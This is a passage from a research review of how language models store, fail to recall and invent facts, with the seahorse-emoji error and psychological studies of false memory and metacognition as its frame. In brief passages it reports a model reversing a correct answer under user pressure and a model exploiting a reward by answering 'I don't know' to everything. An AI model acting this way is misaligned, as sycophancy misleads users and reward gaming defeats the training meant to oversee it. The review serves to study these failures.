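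The definitions exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1²), but all four recall tests only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The fact would seem much easier to store than to recall, even though every test was equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the size of the reported gap still depends partly on the scoring rule.

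Comparing questions of the same format avoids most of this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could often pick out an answer they did not produce, although some may have done so by eliminating the wrong options.

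The effect of reasoning is further evidence of a recall problem. In models designed to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most about 20 per cent of those that were not encoded. These were single facts that need no chain of deductions, so reasoning most likely helped the models retrieve facts they had stored. Xia and colleagues found a similar benefit for English words. Step-by-step reasoning raised production by 31 points compared with a retry that allowed the same number of attempts, but by only 6 points for Chinese words.

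All the facts in this test were true, so the test does not show how reasoning affects a model's answer when the requested item does not exist. Reasoning might help the model detect that it lacks relevant information, or it might help the model build a more convincing answer from related facts.

### Telling a blocked item from an absent one

An item is blocked if the model has stored it but fails to produce it, and absent if the model has not stored it. Repeated failure does not distinguish the two well. The model produced most of the English words it had missed in 21 attempts once it had the first letter. A series of wrong animals from ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that the seahorse emoji does not exist. Wrong answers that are close to the target don't settle the question either, since they occur both for words that exist ("isolationism" for "unilateralism") and for emoji that don't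 (a fish for a seahorse).

The clearest sign of a blocked item is that a correct cue brings it out much more often than a retry or a wrong cue does. Researchers can use this test only when they know the answer, because they need to know which cue is correct. An invented item has no correct cue. If a model receives the first digits of a year and completes a date for the Battle for Wagner, this means very little, since Sok and colleagues' models completed incorrect starts just as readily.

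Researchers could instead give a model many possible beginnings of the battle's date and compare how confidently it continues each one. They would also need to do this for other invented battles, to find out which dates the model favours for battles in general. If one date stood out only for the Battle for Wagner, the model would probably have stored something connected with the name, perhaps from a real battle. Otherwise, its answer would more likely be a guess.

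Even a good test of this kind can only detect what the model has stored, and models can store falsehoods. Nutter and colleagues' models learned about the invented PRISM-4 from thousands of documents, and a cue might help them recall its behavior as it would a real fact. To find out whether an item exists, someone still has to check a source outside the model, such as Unicode's list of emoji.

A model may be able to describe the curled tail that people remember from the seahorse emoji, but no token or sequence of tokens displays that emoji. When the model tries to print it, a fish appears instead, and the reader can see that the output doesn't match the seahorse the model announced. Invented facts usually produce no visible mismatch. If a model gives a year for the origin of entermolecule chemistry, for example, it writes the year in ordinary digits, so the answer looks the same as a correct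 one.

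## How models notice the error and recover from it

Claude printed a unicorn and called it a mistake, but it still maintained that Unicode contains a seahorse emoji. To recover fully, it would have had to conclude that the emoji does not exist. People often conclude that an event never happened to them, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

### How people decide that something never happened

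People can reject a false memory by remembering something that rules it out, which psychologists call recall-to-reject. *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm* (Cadavid, Beato and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways people do this in the word-list experiment. If a list has only three words, people can recall all three and see that the critical lure is not among them. With a longer list, they may reject "sleep" because they noticed that it was the theme and that nobody said it. They may also compare the test word with a similar word they remember. In one study, a participant rejected "cup" because they remembered seeing "mug".

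Cadavid and colleagues tested whether such comparisons reduce false memories. They gave 140 students lists of six words, each related to three lures. For example, one list included "castaway" and "island" and had the lures "water", "boat" and "sea". Students who saw all three lures in the recognition test made fewer false identifications than students who saw only one. Seeing several similar words may have led them to compare the words, or may just have made them more cautious.

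A model does something similar when it lists the real sea-animal emoji and finds no seahorse, as in one of the replies Opper collected, but this check works only if the list is complete.

People can also reason that they would remember an event if it had happened. Strack and Bless (1994), in *Memory for Nonoccurrences*, proposed that people confidently reject an event when it seems memorable and they have no clear memory of it. Wan, Nash and Pennington (2025), in *Are memorability judgements suggestible?*, describe how Strack and Bless tested this by showing participants a series of pictures, nearly all of tools. Later, participants could easily tell that a picture was new if it showed something other than a tool, because such a picture would have stood out. They had much more trouble with new pictures of tools.

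When an item is forgettable, having no memory of it is weak evidence that it was absent, so people look for other clues. Strack and Bless found that one such clue is the word "the" in the question. The same word misled Loftus and Zanni's students about the broken headlight.

*Memory for nonoccurrences* (Ghetti, 2003) also found that people reject striking items they have never seen more reliably than ordinary ones. Participants who were led to believe that other people had forgotten a great deal accepted more of the unseen ordinary items, but no more of the striking ones.

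Not all studies have found evidence of this strategy. In the four experiments in *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence* (Rotello, 1999), how striking people judged an item to be did not predict whether they rejected it.

The inference also requires two separate abilities: judging how memorable an event would have been, and using that judgment to decide whether it happened. Ghetti and Alexander (2004), in *If It Happened, I Would Remember It*, found that even five-year-olds rated striking events as more memorable than ordinary ones. But the youngest children used this difference less than older children and adults did when rejecting false events.

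### What a model would need to make the same inference

For a model, the equivalent reasoning would be "I would know about this if it existed". Let π be the probability that a thing exists before the model checks what it knows. Let k be the probability that the model has information about the thing if it exists, and f the probability that it has such information if it does not. If the model finds no information, then

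P(exists | no information) = π(1 − k) / [π(1 − k) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose π is 0.5 and f is 0. A model that has read about nearly every emoji might have a k of 0.99 for emoji, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the emoji exists to about 1 per cent. For an obscure chemical term, k might be 0.3, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 41 per cent.

To notice and correct the error, a model has to detect that it lacks information about an entity, estimate how likely it would be to have that information if the entity were real, and let the result affect its answer. There is good evidence that models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, but less evidence that they estimate this likelihood. Jung and Gonen found that models respond to invented names much as they do to rare real ones, which suggests that they often fail to distinguish entities that do not exist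 from real ones they would not know about.

Researchers could test this with invented names that are equally unfamiliar but would differ in fame if they were real, such as a country in western Europe and a village in the same region. A model that makes the inference should deny that the country exists but say only that it does not recognize the village.

The seahorse emoji presents a different problem, because people's false memories of it have probably given models information about it. Suppose a model would have a 99 per cent chance of finding information about the emoji if it existed and a 90 per cent chance if it didn't. Finding information would then raise the probability that the emoji exists only from 50 to 52 per cent. A model that doesn't account for false memories will treat the same information as strong evidence.

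People can partly guard against misleading familiarity by checking whether a memory has the detail they would expect. Dodson and Schacter (2002) tested this in *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition* by repeating new words during a recognition test to make them familiar. People who had studied pictures were less likely to mistake these words for ones they had studied than people who had studied only words, apparently because they expected to remember a picture. A model could similarly check whether it knows the seahorse emoji's Unicode number, although it might invent one.

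### Reading back what it has written

After a model prints a fish emoji, it can read the emoji back and compare it with the word "seahorse" a few tokens earlier. This can reveal a wrong item but not a missing one, because a missing item leaves no output to compare.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder it is for models to notice missing lines than added ones. They gave 14 models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, followed by a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers from 0 to 100, penalising both overlooked lines and false reports. They also asked three of the models to find added lines. With poems, all three scored about 99 on added lines, but between 30 and 74 on missing ones.

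Fu and colleagues suggest that attention causes the difference, because a missing line has no key for the model to match. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average. These models were also given the complete original to compare against, which a model asked for a seahorse emoji does not have.

Printing a fish shows only that one attempt failed. Repeated failures are stronger evidence that the emoji doesn't exist if the model reliably prints emoji that do. Suppose the odds that the emoji exists start at 99 to 1 in favour, and the attempts are independent. If the model prints real emoji correctly 90 per cent of the time, three failures change the odds to about 10 to 1 against. If it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, the odds are still about 72 to 1 in favour.

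Claude Sonnet 4 attributed its failures to a problem with displaying emoji and apologised for it. People make a similar mistake when they conclude they must have forgotten an event that never happened.

### Why the search repeats, and what ends it

After a model prints a wrong emoji, the text still contains the claim that the right one exists, so another attempt is a natural continuation. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) includes a response in which the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b considered the dolphin emoji more than 20 times. It wrote "I'm repeating" and "I'm stuck", then returned to the dolphin. It was still searching when the output ended. Kimi K2 printed a unicorn and then a horse three times, but finally wrote that there is no official seahorse emoji.

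Reasoning models also get into loops on ordinary problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a long passage appeared in it at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had produced OpenThinker3-1.5B's training examples, looped in 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent).

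One of the small model's loops closely resembles the seahorse exchange. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated this cycle several times with the same mistake. It detected the problem but did not change the step that caused it.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop in a simpler task. They trained a small transformer to find a goal at the end of one of five paths. In the training examples, a traveller picked a path at random, and after a dead end went back to the start and picked again. The model should have learned to give every path the same probability, but it gave some a slightly higher one, and these differences tended to persist after a dead end. When it always took the most likely path, it tried its favoured path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44 per cent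 of cases.

Letting the model sample less likely paths raised its success rate to about 99 per cent. Training it on examples that favoured untried paths removed the loops, even without sampling. But sampling helped less in a harder version of the task, where the model had not learned which path to take. Its routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

Loops can also become harder to leave. In the harder task, Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. The longer the trained model looped, the more likely it was to continue, with the probability approaching 1.

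These remedies work because one of the paths leads to the goal, but no path leads to a seahorse emoji. A model that avoids repeating itself may only print a wider range of animals. To end the search correctly, it has to stop trying emoji and write something like "there is no seahorse emoji". Sampling might help by occasionally choosing such a sentence. Otherwise, the model may give up while still believing the emoji exists, or continue until it reaches a length limit.

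### Why models miss their own errors

Models often continue from an error without noticing it. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described this as snowballing, where a model that has stated something false often goes on to write things consistent with it. For example, a model that invents a discoverer for a nonexistent effect is more likely to then invent a date for the discovery.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss such errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. Tsui put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. The blind spot is

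B = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's error and 28 per cent of the time after its own, its blind spot, B, is 0.65. The average across 14 open models not trained for reasoning was 0.645. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, scored 0.414.

Tsui attributes this gap to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting themselves. A difference in knowledge cannot explain it, because the errors were identical. In typical collections of example conversations, the median response contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning a model on only 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

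The blind spot probably accounts for a much smaller share of models' natural mistakes than of the errors Tsui inserted, many of which were trivial, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When Tsui presented errors that models had made themselves as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the others.

### Signals inside the model

A model might also detect an error through its activations, independently of the words it has written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for such a signal by steering models off topic. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations and added an unrelated feature to the activations at every token. They set each feature's strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model split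 each response wherever the steered model openly started again, then scored each attempt.

In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they strengthened a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. Its second explanation scored 75, although it included an irrelevant reference to optics.

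Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B improved its answer after a restart in 3.8 per cent of responses, and the four smaller models each did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Responses with a restart | Responses improved after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
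| Instruction to stop if it goes off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |

McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing the model's activations on correctly matched questions and answers with its activations after shuffling the answers. About half of the features were more active on the mismatched text, and the rest were less active. Removing all 26 cut restarts by a quarter but hardly changed the quality of first attempts. Removing random features that were equally active did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts do not need them.

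Visible off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, without an internal monitor that detects steering. McKenzie and colleagues showed this in a control experiment by giving an unsteered copy of the model the openings of off-topic responses as the start of its own answer. The copy restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in the matched comparison. Steering also makes the correction harder, since about 95 per cent of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

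They also examined how the model stayed on topic after a restart while the steering continued. For 447 successful recoveries, they compared the text after the correction with text that the steered model wrote after an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length. On a separate relevance scale, the steered model scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 with the ordinary opening, and 54.5 after its own correction. Having relevant text to continue explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal process, from the wording of the correction, or partly from the researchers' choice of cases where the correction worked.

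*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives better evidence that an internal signal matters for factual errors. Models rarely withdrew a false answer immediately after giving it, even when they could recognise the same mistake in a separate conversation. A truth probe predicted the withdrawals well. Models withdrew an answer only when the probe indicated that they represented it as wrong at that moment. Steering them towards that representation made them withdraw more answers and encouraged them to check further.

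The probe's reading often disagreed with the information the model gave when asked separately, so a model can have the right information and still fail to use it. The signal would also be of little use for a firmly planted belief, because a model that represents an invented company as real has no internal indication that its answer is wrong.

### Whether "wait" does anything

Models often begin a correction with "wait", which they may have learned simply as a common phrase. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, argues that training leads models to overuse self-correction as a figure of speech, and that a model has no internal representation of changing its mind when it writes "wait". But Boggia points out that the phrase becomes part of the context and so affects what the model writes next.

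Tsui tested this effect directly by adding "Wait" after an error in a model's answer. The blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average, and accuracy rose to about two and a half times its previous level. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models had received no extra training, so the added word triggered an ability to correct errors that they already had. But Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, so these results do not show how often it would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

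A model can also learn to restart its answer more often without getting better at correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of noticing an off-topic start and correcting it. The model then restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. When told to watch for off-topic text, Llama 3.3 70B restarted about four times as often, with roughly the same success rate per restart.

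Writing "wait" makes a correction more likely to follow, but it does not guarantee that the model has found a real error or knows the right answer. Each problem in Tsui's tests had a correct answer that the model could often reach, but when a model writes "wait" after printing a fish emoji, there is no correct emoji for it to produce.

Boggia's claim about the model's internals is harder to defend. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* found an internal state that predicts whether a model will withdraw its answer, and changing that state changes whether it does. So some corrections depend on how the model represents its answer, even if others are only a habit of wording.

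### Evidence from outside

Search results, error messages and users can supply information that the model lacks. If a coding agent tries to install a package that nobody has published, the installation fails with an error message. This gives the model text that marks the package's absence, like the markers for missing lines in *AbsenceBench*.

Such feedback matters because models are poor at judging their own answers. Tsui cites work by Huang and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that models give worse feedback on their answers when they aren't told which ones are correct. Other studies attribute this to difficulty detecting and locating errors. Reasoning models have since learned to correct themselves more often, but they still need some sign that an answer is wrong. An invented date for a nonexistent field may not provide one.

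A user's challenge can alert a model to its error, but it can also make the model abandon a correct answer. In one exchange, Claude 4 tried a unicorn and an octopus, then said it did not think there was a seahorse emoji. When the user asked whether it was sure, it said yes, there was one, and printed a wave and a seal. The user then told it to decide for itself, and it answered that no such emoji exists, citing Unicode's 2018 rejection of the proposal.

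The user's question contained no evidence about emoji, so the model was giving in to pressure when it changed its answer to "yes". Its final change was justified, because the rejected proposal is relevant evidence. Both changes might look like open-mindedness to someone who saw only the model's apologies.

To distinguish the two in general, researchers need to challenge correct answers as well as wrong ones. They can also use the d′ score from the over-claiming experiments here. Suppose a model withdraws 60 per cent of its wrong answers when challenged. If it also withdraws 60 per cent of its correct ones, d′ is 0, and the challenges have not helped it tell correct answers from wrong ones. If it withdraws only 10 per cent of its correct answers, d′ is about 1.5.

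Feedback can also change people's confidence that they would remember something. In five experiments with 1,544 people, Wan and colleagues sometimes told participants that they had already seen a picture that was new. Across the first four experiments, participants rated these pictures as slightly less memorable than new pictures without such feedback. Some may have reasoned that if they had seen the picture and forgotten it, it could not be very memorable. A model makes a similar adjustment when a user insists that something exists and the model attributes the disagreement to its own memory.

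A search that finds nothing, like a failure to remember, does not always show that the entity doesn't exist. The absence of a seahorse from Unicode's complete list of emoji shows that there is no seahorse emoji. But if a general web search finds no mention of entermolecule chemistry, the model still has to judge whether a real field with that name would have appeared in the results.

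## Whether models can report what they know

A user who doubts an answer about entermolecule chemistry could ask the model whether it knows the term. The reply is useful only if it depends on what the model has stored, not just on how the question sounds. Psychologists face the same problem with people's reports about their own memories, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

### Monitoring and control

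Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe metacognition as an exchange between two levels. The object level does ordinary work such as recalling a word, and the meta level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the meta level acting on the object level by starting, continuing or stopping a process. A student who senses that they have not yet learned a word is monitoring, and if they keep studying it for that reason, they are also exercising control.

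Either part can fail. In an experiment Nelson and Narens describe, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled only 49 per cent. Such mistakes can come from poor monitoring, since people may check only whether the item is still in short-term memory. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to have the opposite problem. Its activations distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but it was no more likely to abstain on the unanswerable ones.

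Researchers mostly study monitoring by asking people what they think they know. Nelson and Narens do not assume that the answers describe memory accurately. They examine reports as an optics researcher examines a telescope, to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts. Even a distorted report matters, because people act on it when they decide whether to keep searching their memory.

### Scoring a report

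If someone gives a confidence rating with each answer, we can score the ratings in two ways. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. When ratings are well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

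Suppose a model answers five questions, giving confidences of 95, 90 and 70 per cent to three correct answers and 80 and 60 per cent to two wrong ones. Its average confidence is 79 per cent, but it got only 60 per cent right, so it is overconfident. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them (all but 70 against 80), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

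If the model had instead rated every answer at 60 per cent, its calibration would be perfect. But the ratings would not help anyone find the wrong answers, and the AUC would be 0.5, because ties count as half.

Researchers can score yes-or-no reports with d′, as in the over-claiming experiments. Here the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model says it knows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it says it knows. The table shows two hypothetical models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly.

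| Model (illustration) | Said it knew, answer right | Said it knew, answer wrong | Reports that matched the answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to nearly everything | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 of 100 | 0 |
| Distinguishes right from wrong | 72 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 79 of 100 | 1.37 |

The first model's reports match its answers more often, but only because it usually says yes and is usually right.

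Real models show the same pattern. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's reports matched its answers 91 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini's d′ was lower (0.68 against 0.95). The published figures imply that Gemini said it knew the answer to 88 per cent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 53 per cent for Claude.

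A model that can spot hard questions will get a high d′ even if it has no access to its own memory, so a high d′ does not show where a model got its information. Questions about invented things have no correct answers, so researchers can't calculate a d′ from them alone and have to mix them with questions about real things.

### Asking a model about a missing word

Xia and colleagues, who used first letters to help models produce words they had missed, also tested whether the models could describe their own failures. A model could reply to a definition with the word, a label for a tip-of-the-tongue state, or a label for not knowing the word. The researchers then compared failures on words the model could pick out from four options with failures on words it could not.

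They measured the difference with an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report for recognised words) / (odds of one for unrecognised words).

If a model reported the state for half of the recognised words (odds of 1) and a fifth of the others (odds of 0.25), the odds ratio would be 4. The measured ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50, so the reports did not detectably separate the two kinds of failure.

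The researchers got this figure by asking questions in the same conversation, after rejecting the model's wrong answer. In a new conversation, a model may answer about whichever word the definition brings up, such as "isolationism" when the target is "unilateralism". A larger test with new conversations gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.09.

Models differed much more in how often they reported a tip-of-the-tongue state than in how often they could recognise a word but not produce it. Across 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B reported the state 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times, while the number of words a model could recognise but not produce differed by only a factor of four across the fourteen models tested. The reports also depended on context. Llama 3.1 70B reported the state for only 10 of the 1,503 definitions when asked in new conversations. When asked in the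 same conversation as the failed attempt, it reported the state for 78 per cent of the words it could recognise but not produce.

A model's report of what it knows can be wrong. Qwen2.5-72B failed to produce the word "unilateralism" and, after the researchers rejected "isolationism", replied that it did not know the word. Yet it produced the word every time it was given the letter "u".

The strongest objection to this result is that recognition is a poor standard for judging the reports. As the cueing experiments showed, models can pass the multiple-choice test by inference and fail it for words they have stored. If recognised and unrecognised words differ little in what the model has stored, even accurate reports would not separate them well. The comparison also included only 18 to 41 unrecognised words per model in English. The result counts against a strong link between report and recognition,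 but a weak one is still possible.

### Signals that do better than the report

Xia and colleagues also tested whether anything could predict if a model would succeed at naming a word. They compared the model's own ratings with several signals they computed from the model and with two predictors that did not use it.

| Predictor | How the researchers obtained it | AUC for failed against successful naming |
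|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating | The model wrote a number from 0 to 100 before trying | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "yes" | They asked whether it could recognise the word and read the probability of the token "Yes" | 0.52–0.70 |
| Probe | They trained a classifier on its activations before it answered | 0.58–0.72 |
| Spread of answers | They measured how much 20 sampled answers varied | 0.73–0.81 |
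| Probability that the answer is right | They showed the model its own answer and read the probability it gave to the answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Features of the word | They used its frequency, length, number of tokens and source | 0.60–0.61 (English), 0.73–0.75 (Chinese) |
| Other models' failures | They averaged the failures of the other five models on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

The verbal ratings were essentially at chance, even with instructions to use the full range of numbers. A model used only 3 to 19 different values in its ratings, while its probability that an answer was right took between 440 and 1,330, so a written number loses much of the detail in the probabilities.

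The comparison is somewhat uneven because a model gives its rating before it tries to name the word, while the two best signals require it to answer first, in one case 20 times. The fairest comparison is with the probe and the probability of "yes", which are also available before the model answers. Both did better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. Neither the verbal reports nor any of the signals reliably separated recognised from unrecognised failures.

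Xia and colleagues caution against concluding that the model knows when it will fail but doesn't say so. Simple features of the word predicted failure better than every Chinese probe, and the other models' failures predicted it better than any signal from the model itself. Much of the probe's signal probably reflects that some words are hard for every model. The probe can still give a useful warning that an answer is unreliable, but its usefulness doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge.

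However, a model that knew its own memory perfectly would also expect to fail on words that are hard for all models. Words on which one model differs from the rest are more useful for separating self-knowledge from general difficulty. If five models fail to name a word and the sixth succeeds, a signal of self-knowledge in the sixth should predict success, whereas a measure of general difficulty would predict failure.

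### Judging a model by its choices

A model can learn to talk convincingly about its own uncertainty from the many texts in which people discuss theirs. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted methods that researchers use to infer what an animal knows about its own memory from its choices. In some animal experiments, the animal can skip a trial when it is unsure.

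In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of science or trivia questions. Later it sees each question again and can either answer it or pass it to a teammate, whose accuracy it can estimate from earlier rounds. The aim is for the pair to get as many correct answers as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong.

Ackerman tested 17 model versions released between early 2024 and August 2025. Many were more likely to delegate questions they had originally missed. After controlling for features such as topic and question length, the correlation between earlier accuracy and the decision to answer was at most 0.3. When Ackerman replaced accuracy with a measure of how uncertain the model's original answer had been, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

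Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained a real advantage from this. Its team scored 5.4 percentage points higher on the science questions and 8.6 points higher on the trivia than either the model or the teammate would have alone.

A model may be judging how difficult a question is rather than whether it knows the answer. The models did rely on clues to difficulty, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on them. Ackerman controlled for the questions' visible features and, where available, the models' own estimates of how many educated people would know the answer. These controls don't remove the effect of clues that Ackerman didn't measure.

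The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman gave the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was incorrect without showing that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model needs to work out what it would have said. As a comparison, Ackerman told the model that its previous response had been lost in transmission and asked it to choose again.

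Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then checked whether the models could be picking at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise to their choices. None of these strategies explained the results for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions.

A simpler explanation remains possible. A model told that its answer was wrong may treat the question as a trick and avoid the option that seems most obvious. That option would usually be its own earlier answer, so the model could avoid it without representing anything about itself. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. If they were working out their earlier answers, they should have found it easiest to avoid the ones they were sure of.

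### Training a model to know what it knows

Researchers have tried to train models to make such judgments since at least 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that work from 2022 trained models, with some success, to predict whether they knew an answer without seeing it. Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking a model for the probability that its answer is correct gave one of the best signals in Xia and colleagues' comparison. The main objection to the early training results is that a model can learn to predict success from the kind of question, for instance by learning that it does better on films than on minor historical events.

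Park and colleagues developed a method that rewards a model for both answering correctly and reporting accurately. For each question, they gave the model

R = C + A,

where C is 1 if its answer was correct and A is 1 if its separate report of whether it knew the answer matched the result. A correct answer with "yes" earns 2 points, a wrong answer with "yes" earns none, and anything with "no" earns 1.

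C is necessary because a model can otherwise exploit the reward. When Park and colleagues rewarded only A, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which let it report accurately that it did not know the answers.

Ordinary training adjusts a model after a single response, but this reward depends on responses in two separate conversations. Park and colleagues therefore used an evolution strategy. At each step they made N copies of the model, added a small random change ε_i to the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on both kinds of question. They then updated the weights θ by

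θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ_i F_i ε_i,

where F_i is copy i's score relative to the average and α sets the size of the step. The weights move towards changes that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

The training had a large effect. In Qwen2.5 3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly higher than in the commercial models Park and colleagues tested, and the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.75. The model also got more questions right (51 per cent, up from 36), so the training affected its answers as well as its reports. In another test, the researchers told the model to reply "I don't know" when it did not know an answer, an instruction they had not used in training. It chose appropriately between answering and abstaining 78 per cent of the time, up from 60.

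The choice of target matters because a model can become well calibrated, or learn when to abstain, without getting much better at reporting which answers it knows. An existing method that trains a model to calibrate its confidence cut Qwen2.5 3B's average calibration error from 73 to 2 per cent, but raised d′, which measures this reporting ability, only from 0.29 to 0.41. Another method trains a model to abstain from questions beyond its knowledge. It raised the 1.5B base model's score on the method's own measure of success from 15 to 93 per cent, while d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

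Park and colleagues also tried to rule out cue familiarity as an explanation. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained it to report its knowledge using only real trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its newly acquired knowledge.

This experiment does not support the conclusion well. The model answered about half of the questions correctly, which suggests that the test included the half it had trained on. It could then have done well just by recognising those questions, which is a form of cue familiarity.

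Another problem with the score of 0.65 is that it is based on very few "yes" replies. After training, the model's reports matched its answers 48.97 per cent of the time, and it got 48.91 per cent of the questions wrong. With a positive d′, these figures can be this close only if the model said "no" to nearly every question.

The results in other languages also show that a higher d′ may have little practical value. On Chinese questions, training raised the same model's d′ from 0.08 to 0.29. But the published figures imply that the share of wrongly answered questions for which it reported knowing the answer also rose, from about 93 to about 97 per cent. The improvement on other English question sets was much larger, though getting better at recognising hard questions would also improve results there.

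### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

A more direct way to test introspection is to change a model's internal state and check whether it can report the change. In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into them, then steered their activations towards a concept in some trials. The models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept. The prompt was the same with or without the injection, so a correct report had to depend on the model's internal state.

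Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They excluded garbled and irrelevant responses. Neither model reported an injection in the small number of trials without one.

| Result at the best layer for each measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
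| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |

"Apple" made up 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but most were common, concrete and pleasant words.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it was. Two further results support this conclusion. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections about as often as when steering continued during the response, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the response than wrong ones. The continued steering probably pushed the model towards the right word as it wrote.

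Steering may also just make a model more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple questions whose answer was clearly no, but more with questions that resembled the original prompt. At many layers, the models reported an injection in another model as often as in themselves. Even at one of the best layers, Qwen reported in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Reports of injected thoughts were more common than that, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain all of them.

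Models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which a model denied any injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. The late layers then reversed this.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the strongest objection. In Lindsey's design, unusual internal states occur only in trials with an injection, so a model that detects anything unusual will seem to detect injections. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without an injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classed these as injected thoughts. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

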